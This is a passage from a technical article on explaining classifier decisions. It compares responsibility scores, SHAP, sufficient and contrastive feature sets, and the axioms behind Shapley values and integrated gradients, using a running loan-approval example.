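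A second experiment used credit card transactions with continuous features, so the researchers had to divide each feature into ranges. The distribution of top RESP features stayed much the same with 10 to 500 ranges. SHAP's top features became more evenly spread as the ranges grew narrower, because fewer transactions shared a range. With 500 ranges, the top RESP feature was among SHAP's top four for 75 percent of the transactions, and the top SHAP feature was among RESP's top four for 67 percent.

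### Equal scores for unequal roles

Q's three features all have responsibility 1/2, yet income plays a larger part than the others. Both pairs of changes that would get Q the loan include income, combined with either savings or a guarantor. Responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest contingency set, not on how many such sets there are. Q's SHAP scores do reflect the difference, with −5/24 for income and −2/24 for each of the others.

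Stopping at the smallest set can also make a feature's RESP score fall when the feature gains influence. Suppose the bank adds a rule that refuses anyone whose guarantor is bankrupt, and one applicant in 10,000 has such a guarantor. P's guarantor is solvent, but now passes the single-change test because the bank would refuse P if the guarantor were bankrupt. The calculation therefore stops at the empty contingency set and gives a score of 0.0001, down from 1/4 under the old rule, even though the guarantor now has one more way to affect P's loan.

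Listing every minimal cause, instead of reducing each feature to a number, avoids both problems. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) do this for neural networks with yes/no inputs in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. Their algorithm rules out whole groups of changes at once, and it handled cases with up to 28 features within three minutes each. They found more than one minimal cause in 68.7 percent of their test cases. For Q, the list would contain two causes, income with savings and income with a guarantor, and a reader could see that income belongs to both.

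Another option is to average over contingencies. Income becomes decisive for Q if either of the other features changes first, so both contingency sets of size one work for it. Only one of the two works for savings, because gaining a guarantor first does not help. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) builds a score on this idea, taking a weighted average over many choices of which variables to change and which to hold fixed. It proves that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the variable is an actual cause. The weights can also make far-fetched contingencies count for less, whereas RESP averages over the values of the feature in question but uses the most favourable contingency, however rare. However, the analyst has to choose the weights and supply a full causal model, and a calculation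 based on samples can miss a contingency that rarely comes up.

Urbaniak and colleagues also give a case where equal scores are misleading for another reason. A bank rejects every woman outright and checks credit scores only for men. A woman with bad credit applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender would not have got her the loan, because she would then have failed the credit check, and neither would improving only her credit. Gender and credit therefore each have responsibility 1/2, like Q's income and savings, although the bank never looked at her credit. To separate the two, Urbaniak and colleagues add a variable for whether she failed a credit check, and she did not fail one. If she had been a man and this variable had kept its value, she would have got the loan, so her gender is a cause and her credit is not.

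That scenario is odd, because this bank would have failed a man with her credit. Chockler and Halpern consider ruling out contingencies that contradict how the world works. Someone who can only run the classifier also cannot distinguish this bank from a second bank that always checks both features, because the two would approve and reject exactly the same people. Whether credit was a reason for the rejection depends on whether one wants to know how the program reached its answer or which inputs would have led to a different one. A court hearing a discrimination case would care about how the program reached its answer, while the applicant would need both answers to know that better credit alone will not get her a loan from the first bank.

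### Contingencies that change too much

The original definition can also count a feature as a cause when it plays no part in the outcome. For example, an applicant may have savings but neither income nor a guarantor. This applicant needs only income to get the loan, and a guarantor would be superfluous. Yet the missing guarantor has responsibility 1/3, because if the contingency adds income and removes the savings, the application is still denied, and adding a guarantor then gets it approved. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, the missing guarantor's RESP score is 1/6.

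Halpern discusses a case with the same structure. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. In fact A loads the gun, B does not fire and C does. Under the original definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because it would have been decisive if B had fired and C had not. Halpern and Pearl later required the outcome to stay the same when only part of the contingency takes effect. Under this requirement, A's loading the gun is not a cause, and neither is the missing guarantor, since the applicant would get the loan with the new income alone.

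Halpern's 2015 modification is stricter and simpler. Variables outside the cause can now be held only at their actual values. A cause can then consist of several features, so P's savings and guarantor together are one cause of the approval. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) defines the degree of responsibility for each part of a cause under this definition as 1 divided by the sum of the number of features in the cause and the number of variables held fixed. P's savings and guarantor still get 1/2 each, while the superfluous guarantor in the other example drops from 1/3 to 0. Halpern doubts that anyone can prove a definition of causation right, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

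The modified definition also applies when features influence one another. If P's guarantor would withdraw once P spent the savings, the savings are a cause by themselves. The guarantor is no longer part of any minimal cause, because P would keep the loan if only the guarantor left. The responsibilities change from 1, 1/2 and 1/2 to 1, 1 and 0, although the classifier is the same. In a case study by Strobel and colleagues on the US food assistance programme SNAP, ignoring the links between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9 percent of those causes were spurious. The 14.9 percent figure depends on the causal model they assumed for the households' data.

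### Responsibility in image classifiers

Researchers have also applied responsibility to pixels. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) uses the same formula, 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of the smallest contingency set, and proves that its simplified definition of a cause agrees with actual causation if the areas of the image are independent. Trying every set of pixels would take far too long, so the tool ReX divides the image into a few large parts, covers some of them, runs the classifier on the result, and then subdivides the parts with high responsibility (*You Only Explain Once*, 2023). *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies ReX to medical scans.

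ReX instead looks for parts that are enough to keep the label when everything else is covered. If the smallest such set has five parts, each of them gets 1/5. If "covered" means absent, this rule gives all three features in P a score of 1/2, because income secures the loan only when combined with savings or a guarantor. The original formula gives income a score of 1, because removing income alone is enough to lose the loan.

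## Feature sets that guarantee or overturn an outcome

ReX searches for features that are enough to keep an outcome, while the original responsibility formula is based on changes that overturn it. Researchers in formal explainability, who use logic to prove facts about classifiers, have defined both ideas exactly.

A set of features S guarantees the outcome for instance x if every input that shares x's values on S gets the same output:

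$$f(y)=f(x)\quad\text{for all inputs } y \text{ with } y_S=x_S$$

S is a sufficient set if it guarantees the outcome and no smaller part of it does. A set C can overturn the outcome if at least one input differs from x only on features in C and gets a different output:

$$f(y)\neq f(x)\quad\text{for some input } y \text{ with } y_i=x_i \text{ for every } i\notin C$$

A set of features C is contrastive if it can overturn the outcome and no smaller part of it can. Researchers call the two kinds of set abductive and contrastive explanations.

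| Applicant | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| P (approved) | {income, savings}, {income, guarantor} | {income}, {savings, guarantor} |
| Q (denied) | {income}, {savings, guarantor} | {income, savings}, {income, guarantor} |

P's income and savings guarantee the loan with or without a guarantor. Q's lack of income is enough for a denial, and so is having neither savings nor a guarantor. When features do not influence one another, the contrastive sets are also the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition.

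### How each list determines the other

A set S of features guarantees the outcome exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive set. If some contrastive set shares no feature with S, changing the features in that contrastive set can overturn the outcome while everything in S stays the same, so S does not guarantee the outcome. Conversely, if S does not guarantee the outcome, some input agrees with x on S but gets a different output. The features on which that input differs from x can overturn the outcome, so they include a contrastive set, and none of them are in S. The sufficient sets are therefore the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive set. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the contrastive sets are the minimal sets that share a feature with every sufficient set.

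For P, a set that intersects both {income} and {savings, guarantor} must contain income and one of the other two features, which gives P's two sufficient sets. Conversely, a set that intersects both sufficient sets must contain either income or both savings and guarantor. Q swaps P's two lists, so the same check covers Q.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, used Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems to prove this duality for classifiers. They combine x's feature values with the false statement that the classifier gives x some other output, which produces a contradiction. A sufficient set is a minimal group of feature values that contradicts the false statement. A contrastive set is a minimal group whose removal ends the contradiction. In practice, a program that has a complete list of either kind of set can derive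 the other list.

If a contrastive set has only one member, that feature passes the single-change test. By the duality, the feature also belongs to every sufficient set, and Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call it necessary. P's income is necessary, while Q has no necessary feature. They add that necessity could be defined by contrastive sets instead, but this is a mistake, because P's income belongs to both sufficient sets but not to the contrastive set {savings, guarantor}.

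Contrastive sets also correspond to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give a different answer. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, point out that this holds when the alteration is measured by the number of features changed, and "minimal" means that no smaller subset of those changes would be enough. Removing P's savings and guarantor is minimal in this sense because removing either alone would not change the answer, even though removing income takes fewer changes. The size of each change does not count, so turning one pixel from black to white is as small an alteration as dimming it slightly.

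### Three ways to be unimportant

A feature is relevant for an instance if it belongs to at least one sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that the same features are relevant if contrastive sets are used instead. For each feature in a sufficient set, some contrastive set contains that feature and no other member of the sufficient set, since otherwise one could drop the feature and the set would still be sufficient. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that every feature in a contrastive set belongs to a sufficient set.

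All three features are relevant for P and for Q, the two applicants whose features substitute for each other or have to change together. For the other six applicants in the loan table, the relevant features are exactly those that pass the single-change test, so using relevance instead changes the result only for P and Q.

There are now three senses in which a feature can be unimportant:

| Feature | Fails the single-change test | Irrelevant | Dummy |
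|---|---|---|---|
| P's income | no | no | no |
| P's savings | yes | no | no |
| Missing guarantor of an applicant with savings only | yes | yes | no |
| Favourite colour, which the form asks for and the rule ignores | yes | yes | yes |

A feature can fail the single-change test without being irrelevant or a dummy, as P's savings do. The applicant who has only savings has just one sufficient set, {income}, because the lack of income guarantees the outcome. The missing guarantor is therefore irrelevant for this applicant, but it is not a dummy, since a guarantor would change the outcome for someone with income and no savings. The three properties differ only for individual instances. A feature that is not a dummy passes the single-change test for some instance and is relevant there, so only a dummy is irrelevant for every instance.

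Huang and Marques-Silva stress that irrelevance is a demanding condition. If a set of features guarantees the outcome, it still does so if we remove an irrelevant feature. A rule that explains the decision without superfluous conditions therefore never includes an irrelevant feature. This is why Huang and Marques-Silva use irrelevance as a standard for judging Shapley scores.

### Ties, impossible inputs and large models

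A feature is either relevant or not, so relevance does not rank P's income above P's savings. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, give an example with three features in which every pair is both a sufficient set and a contrastive set, so neither kind of set distinguishes the features. But seven altered inputs that change exactly two features get a different label, and holding one feature fixed rules out six, five or three of them, depending on the feature. They base their score on such counts.

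In large models, nearly every feature can be relevant. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote of 101 yes/no features, and all of them are "yes". Any 51 features form a sufficient set, so there are about 2 × 10²⁹ such sets and all 101 features are relevant. Calling them all relevant is correct, since they have equal roles, but it does not help anyone who wants a short explanation. A single sufficient set can also be large. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) computed sufficient sets for 3,755 predictions on datasets with 7 to 60 features. The sets averaged 9.0 features for ensembles of decision trees and 19.7 for small neural networks.

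One reply is to weaken the guarantee. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes a version in which the outcome only has to stay the same with a chosen probability when the remaining features vary at random. If 75 percent is enough, P's income is a sufficient set by itself. But fixing more features can now lower this probability. For an applicant with income and savings but no guarantor, fixing income gives a 75 percent chance of approval, while fixing both income and the missing guarantor gives 50 percent. This makes minimal sets hard to find even for a single decision tree. If the probability is averaged over all instances, however, fixing another feature never lowers it. Bassan and colleagues use this to find minimal sets for a whole model efficiently, even for neural networks if a fixed dataset supplies the inputs. These sets describe the model in general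 and do not explain the decision on P's loan.

A different objection is that "all inputs" includes inputs that never occur. Checking only possible inputs addresses this but can make a dummy feature relevant, as Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*. Suppose a record gives a person's sex and whether the person is pregnant, and a program reads only the pregnancy entry. For a man, "not pregnant" guarantees the output. Once we exclude pregnant men as impossible, "male" guarantees it too, although the program never reads the person's sex.

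Dependencies like this can also increase the number of sufficient sets. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier uses only the last feature, which is 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. With 21 features, all equal to 1, any ten of the first twenty guarantee the output, which adds 184,756 sufficient sets to the one containing only the last feature. They therefore keep a set only if no other guaranteeing set covers all the same possible inputs and more. "Not pregnant" covers women as well as men, so it replaces "male". In the 21-feature example, only the set containing the last feature remains. This restriction makes sufficient sets considerably harder to compute.

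### Guarantees over a sample

Another way to exclude impossible inputs is to replace "all inputs" with "all inputs in a sample", such as the bank's past applications. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui note that checking a feature set then takes one pass through the records, whatever the classifier (*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, 2024). For 10,000 records with 30 features, that is at most 300,000 comparisons.

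The weakness is that a set may guarantee the outcome only because the sample lacks a counterexample. If the sample consists of P and Q, then "has savings" is enough to explain P's approval and "has no income" is enough to explain Q's denial. An applicant with savings and no income fits both explanations. Always citing income would avoid the conflict in this sample. But Amgoud and colleagues proved that no method can, in every sample, avoid such conflicts, explain each instance, and leave out every feature that the sample does not require. They propose methods that always give consistent explanations but may include unneeded features.

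A guarantee over past customers may be enough for a bank explaining an ordinary loan, but someone certifying a safety system also needs to know whether the guarantee holds for inputs that nobody has recorded. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that most feature sets from popular tools that treat the model as a black box do not guarantee the prediction over all inputs.

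### The cost of finding the sets

Over the full input space, fixing more features never breaks a guarantee. Marques-Silva explains that one can therefore find a sufficient set by starting with all the features fixed and trying to free each in turn. For P, freeing income breaks the guarantee, so income stays fixed. Savings can be freed, but the guarantor must then stay fixed, which leaves {income, guarantor}. Trying the guarantor before savings gives {income, savings} instead. With n features this takes n checks, but each check covers all inputs, and its difficulty depends on the model.

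*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this difficulty for models built from trees and rules. In the table, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The last row relies on the result that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) discusses.

| Model | Finding one sufficient or contrastive set |
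|---|---|
| Single decision tree | polynomial time |
| Ensemble with a fixed number of trees | polynomial time, but the exponent can grow with the number of trees |
| Ensemble with any number of trees | hard, even if every tree is small |
| List or set of if-then rules | hard, even if every rule is short |
| Neural network | hard |

The result for if-then rules is surprising because people often recommend such models as easy to interpret. Even for decision trees, finding the smallest sufficient set, rather than one that merely has no superfluous member, is NP-hard. But *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that an algorithm can list all the contrastive sets of a tree's decision in polynomial time, and this list shows which features are relevant. The tree's path doesn't show this, because it can include irrelevant features. If the loan tree asks about savings first, the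 path for the applicant who has only savings includes savings, which are irrelevant to that denial. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), finding the smallest sufficient set is harder for an ensemble of linear models than for an ensemble of trees, even when the number of models is fixed.

These results concern the worst case, and the search can be much faster in practice. In their 2026 experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues used a laptop to explain ensembles with 50 trees per class. Finding a sufficient set took 1.5 seconds on average, finding a contrastive set took 0.8 seconds, and no search reached the five-minute limit. The contrastive sets averaged about two features, and at least half contained only one, so at least half of the predictions had a feature that passes the single-change test. In Datta and colleagues' income data, more than half of the people had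 no such feature.

A contrastive set guarantees only that one particular altered input gets a different output. The same paper strengthens this guarantee by adding a list of features that must keep their values for the new outcome to be certain. For example, an applicant with only income can get the loan by acquiring savings as long as the income remains, with or without a guarantor. These lists averaged 8.2 features for the tree ensembles and 20.6 for the neural networks, so a change to one or two features may be reliable only if many others stay the same.

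Those networks had just two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 neurons. Researchers settle for weaker results on larger networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* first replaces the network with a simpler one, chosen so that any set of features that guarantees the simple network's output also guarantees the original's. The set may contain unnecessary features, which the method removes as it makes the simple network more detailed.

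*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) obtained guaranteeing sets for a ResNet, a deep image classifier, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where exact methods are too slow. The method saves time by freeing many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately would not justify this, for the same reason that P can lose either savings or the guarantor but not both, so the method calculates an upper limit on the pixels' joint effect. This limit may be higher than the true effect, so the method may keep pixels that it could have freed. The guarantee covers only images close to the original. Small changes in the brightness of pixels outside the set cannot alter the label, but covering those pixels with a black patch may still do so.

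## The axioms proposed for attribution scores

Sufficient and contrastive sets sort features into relevant and irrelevant but do not measure how much each feature matters. The axioms apply to scores meant to measure this. Let $A_i(x,x',f)$ be the score of feature i for model f and instance x, relative to baseline x′. The output f(x) may be a label coded as 0 or 1, or a quantity such as a probability.

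### Dummy and sensitivity

Two of the axioms concern which features matter at all. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that never affects the output:

$$f(y[i:=b])=f(y)\ \text{ for all inputs } y \text{ and values } b\quad\Rightarrow\quad A_i(x,x',f)=0$$

The favourite colour on the bank's form, for example, should get no credit for P's loan. A score that divides the credit equally among all the entries on the form breaks this axiom, and SHAP scores can break it too when features are correlated.

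The sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues requires a score other than zero in one situation:

$$x_j=x'_j\ \text{ for all } j\neq i\ \text{ and }\ f(x)\neq f(x')\quad\Rightarrow\quad A_i(x,x',f)\neq 0$$

If the two inputs differ in a single feature, only that feature can account for the difference in their outputs. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature moves slightly from its current value, violates this axiom. For example, a function of one feature might rise from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and stay flat afterwards. Between a baseline of 0 and an instance of 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Neural networks often have such flat stretches.

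Neither axiom determines the scores in most cases. Dummy requires a score of zero for features the model never uses, but it also permits a zero for any other feature. Requiring a nonzero score for every other feature would be too strong for a single decision. If an applicant has only savings, the missing guarantor is irrelevant to the denial, even though that feature is not a dummy. Sensitivity applies only when the instance and the baseline differ in one feature, so it does not apply to P and Q, which differ in three.

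Suppose a program flags an application for inspection when two yes/no entries disagree, such as "employed" on the form and "employed" in the tax records. This rule is the exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one entry is 1. Let the baseline be (0,0) and the instance (1,1), neither of which the program flags. Changing the form's entry first raises the output from 0 to 1, and changing the tax entry then returns it to 0. Reversing the order reverses these contributions, so each entry's contributions of 1 and −1 average to a Shapley score of 0. Yet changing either entry of (1,1) alone would get the application flagged, so both pass the single-change test.

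These scores break none of the axioms. Neither feature is a dummy, and sensitivity does not apply because the inputs differ in two features. Any score that treats the two entries alike and sums to the difference in output must be zero for both. One can defend the zeros because (1,1) and (0,0) have the same output, so there is no difference to explain. But someone who reads a zero as "this feature did not matter" will be wrong about both entries. If we instead compare (1,1) with the average output over all four combinations, each entry scores −1/4.

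The loan rule can produce an even more misleading result when P is compared with an applicant who has steady income but neither savings nor a guarantor, and so gets no loan. Both applicants have steady income, so income's Shapley score is 0, while savings and the guarantor score 1/2 each. The single-change test gives the opposite result for all three features, since only P's income passes it. The scores correctly divide the difference between the two applicants, but they do not show what P's loan depends on.

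### Axioms that fix the sizes

Completeness requires the scores to account for the whole difference in output:

$$\sum_i A_i(x,x',f)=f(x)-f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues most value the requirement that scores add up to the difference between two outputs when people use the output as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. Responsibility violates this requirement, because P's responsibilities of 1, 1/2 and 1/2 add up to 2, while the outputs for P and Q differ by 1.

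Sundararajan and colleagues also stated that completeness implies sensitivity. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that this does not hold for every method. A method could assign the entire difference in output to an unchanged feature and nothing to the one that changed. The implication holds if unchanged features always score zero, a condition Lundberg and Lee call missingness.

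Linearity concerns a model h built out of two others, f and g. For any fixed instance and baseline,

$$h=a f+b g\quad\Rightarrow\quad A_i(h)=a\,A_i(f)+b\,A_i(g)$$

Under linearity, if a bank averages the outputs of two models, each feature's score should be the average of its scores in the two. Responsibility also violates linearity. With P's income fixed, the loan rule is savings OR guarantor, which equals savings + guarantor − savings × guarantor. P's savings have responsibility 1 for the first term, 0 for the second and 1 for the product. Linearity would therefore require their responsibility for the OR to be 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, but it is 1/2.

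Symmetry requires equal scores for features with interchangeable roles. If swapping features i and j never changes the output, then

$$x_i=x_j\ \text{ and }\ x'_i=x'_j\quad\Rightarrow\quad A_i(x,x',f)=A_j(x,x',f)$$

Using a single fixed order instead of averaging over all orders breaks this axiom but keeps completeness, linearity and dummy. Moving from Q to P in the order income, savings, guarantor attributes the whole loan to savings and none of it to the guarantor, although the guarantor could have had the same effect.

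Several axioms go by the name of monotonicity. The one closest to Shapley's formula compares two value functions v and w:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\geq w(S\cup\{i\})-w(S)\ \text{ for all } S\not\ni i\quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i(v)\geq\phi_i(w)$$

If a developer changes a model so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every situation, that feature's score should not fall. Dividing the total in proportion to what each feature adds alone breaks this rule. Suppose two features are worth 1 each alone and 4 together, so each gets 2. Now let the second be worth 3 alone and the pair 6. The first feature still adds 1 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, but its score drops to 1.5, a quarter of 6.

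A change of units should not alter a score either. If T rescales one feature and shifts its zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, affine scale invariance requires

$$A(x,x',f)=A\bigl(T(x),T(x'),f\circ T^{-1}\bigr)$$

where $f\circ T^{-1}$ is the same model adapted to the new units. A popular score that multiplies a feature's value by its gradient breaks this. If a model simply outputs the temperature in Celsius, a reading of 20 °C scores 20 × 1 = 20. The same reading in Fahrenheit is 68, with a gradient of 5/9, and it scores about 37.8.

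Implementation invariance requires that two programs with the same output for every input get the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can produce different internal parameters that compute the same function, and that this difference should not affect an explanation. They show that two established methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, break the axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example with Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley's formula to a network one layer at a time. Suppose a network multiplies three features, all 1 in the instance and 0 in the baseline. If it multiplies the first two together and then multiplies the result by the third, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the last two, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Applying the formula to the whole product gives each feature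 1/3.

An implementation-invariant score is the same for the bank that rejects women without looking at their credit and the bank that always checks both features, although a court may need to distinguish them.

### Why the Shapley value is unique

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one formula satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity for every value function on a finite set of features. (His own list has three axioms because one of them covers both completeness and dummy.) Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with simple games in which a set of features is worth 1 if it contains every member of a fixed group T, and 0 otherwise. Features outside T are dummies and get 0. Those in T are interchangeable, so they share the total of 1 equally. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines all the scores.

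We can follow these steps for P with Q as the baseline. The loan rule equals

$$\text{income}\times\text{savings}+\text{income}\times\text{guarantor}-\text{income}\times\text{savings}\times\text{guarantor}$$

The first product gives 1/2 each to income and savings, the second gives 1/2 each to income and the guarantor, and the third subtracts 1/3 from each of the three. Income gets 2/3 in total, and savings and the guarantor get 1/6 each. These scores match the 16/24, 4/24 and 4/24 found by averaging over the orders.

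H. P. Young showed in 1985 that completeness, symmetry and the monotonicity axiom for value functions are enough, since the dummy axiom follows from them. In a game where every set is worth 0, completeness and symmetry give every feature a score of 0. A dummy feature in any other game also adds nothing, so monotonicity forces its score to be 0 too. Lundberg and Lee later claimed that symmetry was also redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with scores computed by adding features in a single fixed order. These scores satisfy the remaining axioms, but when the function is a product of three features, they give the whole value to the last one.

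### Integrated gradients

Features such as income in dollars can change gradually, and there the four axioms of 1953 no longer single out one method. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which moves all the features from the baseline to the instance together in a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 s_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $s_i(t)$ is the gradient for feature i at the point a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the instance.

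For the function that levels off at 1, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, so it now reflects the earlier rise despite the flat stretch. Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points and can check the sum against the difference in output. The factor in front of the integral makes the score zero for any feature at its baseline value. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels always score zero, and Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a problem if the picture shows a blackbird.

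Integrated gradients is related to the Shapley value, which also moves from the baseline to the instance but changes one feature at a time, in every possible order. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version baseline Shapley. If we split each feature's change into many small steps and apply Shapley's formula to the steps, most orders stay close to the straight line from the baseline to the instance. For smooth functions, the result approaches integrated gradients as the steps shrink.

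The two methods disagree about $f=x_1^2x_2$, with baseline (0,0) and instance (1,1). On the straight line both features equal t, so

$$IG_1=\int_0^1 2t\cdot t\,dt=\tfrac23,\qquad IG_2=\int_0^1 t^2\,dt=\tfrac13$$

For baseline Shapley, neither feature achieves anything while the other is 0, so whichever comes second adds the whole 1. Each scores 1/2.

The loan classifier has no gradients, because its features are either present or absent. We have to define outputs for values in between before we can apply integrated gradients. The last section's formula for the loan rule gives scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which match the Shapley values. If we square income in that formula, all eight applicants get the same decisions, but the scores become 5/6, 1/12 and 1/12. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two formulas give different outputs for fractional incomes, which no applicant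 has.

### Corrections to the uniqueness claims

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for uniqueness in two steps, both of which are false as stated. The first is that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the instance, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second is that, among path methods, only the one that follows a straight line preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, also satisfy the axioms.

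Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that straight lines are not the only paths that preserve symmetry. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features start at the same value and end at the same value. Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight in that case and curved otherwise. They call the construction artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. They also corrected the proof of completeness, which had assumed too little about the function. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient along the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), so integrated gradients are undefined for that path.

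Lundstrom and colleagues disproved the first step. The original argument relied on Eric Friedman's theorem about sharing costs, where higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, so its scores must be allowed to be negative, and this admits paths that double back. For example, let $f=x_1x_2$, with a path that starts at (0,0), goes once round the unit square through (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1) back to (0,0), then goes through (1,0) to (1,1). Feature 1's score doesn't change while feature 2 is 0, and it falls by 1 when feature 1 drops from 1 to 0 while feature 2 is 1. The final scores are −1 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2. These scores satisfy all four axioms, even though feature 1's score is negative and raising feature 1 never lowers the output.

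To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its value in the instance never lowers the output, no score may be negative. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths that never double back. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both belong to this class, so a further axiom has to choose between them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that each of the following sets of conditions leaves only integrated gradients:

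| Methods considered | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Methods that use one path, without doubling back | symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth models | completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth models | products of powers divide their value by exponent, and scores carry over from polynomial approximations to the model itself |

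### The axioms that decide between the two methods

Symmetric monotonicity compares features across models. If the gradient for feature i in one model is no larger than the gradient for feature j in another everywhere between the baseline and the instance, then i's score per unit of change must be no larger than j's. Together with dummy and completeness, this determines the scores for $x_1^2x_2$. The gradient for feature 2 is $x_1^2$, the same as the gradient for feature 1 in $x_1^3/3$. That second function doesn't depend on feature 2, so dummy and completeness give its whole value of 1/3 to feature 1. Because the gradients match, feature 2 must also score 1/3 in $x_1^2x_2$, which leaves 2/3 for feature 1. Baseline Shapley gives feature 2 a score of 1/2, so it violates the axiom.

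The result matches the rule in the last row of the table, since the exponents 2 and 1 give the features shares of two thirds and one third. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider an equal split naive for a function such as $x_1^{100}x_2$, where integrated gradients gives feature 1 a share of 100/101.

But the exponents depend on how the features are recorded. Let $x_1$ be the side length of a box's square base and $x_2$ the box's height, so that the volume is $x_1^2x_2$. If the records contain the area of the base instead of its side, the volume is area times height, and integrated gradients gives 1/2 to each feature. Affine scale invariance covers a change from metres to feet but not from side to area. Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each feature whether the records contain the side or the area, because it uses only the baseline and instance values of each feature.

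Sundararajan and Najmi argue that, among methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance, only integrated gradients also satisfies proportionality and only baseline Shapley also satisfies demand monotonicity. Their reduction to cost sharing has the same gap as the 2017 argument, and adding non-decreasing positivity closes it for integrated gradients. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For the cube of $x_1+x_2$ at (5,1), integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, whereas baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46.

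Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising its value in the instance never lowers its score. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two amounts, one based on income and one on collateral, and the collateral limit is 1. If the income limit rises from 0.5 to 2, the loan grows from 0.5 to 1. The integrated-gradients score for income falls from 0.5 to 0 because collateral now limits the loan, and this violates the axiom. The baseline Shapley score rises from 0.25 to 0.5. (For limits of 5 and 1, Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5, but their formula gives 1/2 each.) The score of zero is more informative for a customer who wants a larger loan, since a higher income would no longer help. But a customer whose income has risen may find it odd that income now gets no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the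 two methods somewhat subjective in a case like this.

### Whether scores should add up

Writers use "additivity" both for linearity and for the requirement that scores sum to a total. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, object mainly to the second. In a linear model with independent features, each score is the separate effect of one feature, and the effects add up. Complex models combine features in ways that don't have separate effects, so a reader who interprets the scores that way will be misled. For example, P's savings and guarantor score 1/6 each relative to Q. Removing either one doesn't change P's loan, but removing both eliminates it, and neither result matches the scores.

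Hancox-Li and Kumar also doubt that any axiom is desirable for every purpose. They report that game theorists had called some of Shapley's axioms "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent" long before anyone applied them to classifiers. In one user study, SHAP did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, while in another it produced explanations that fitted people's intuitions. They do not reject additivity in every case, but they want researchers to start with what users need in a particular setting, and they see a uniqueness theorem as poor evidence of those needs.

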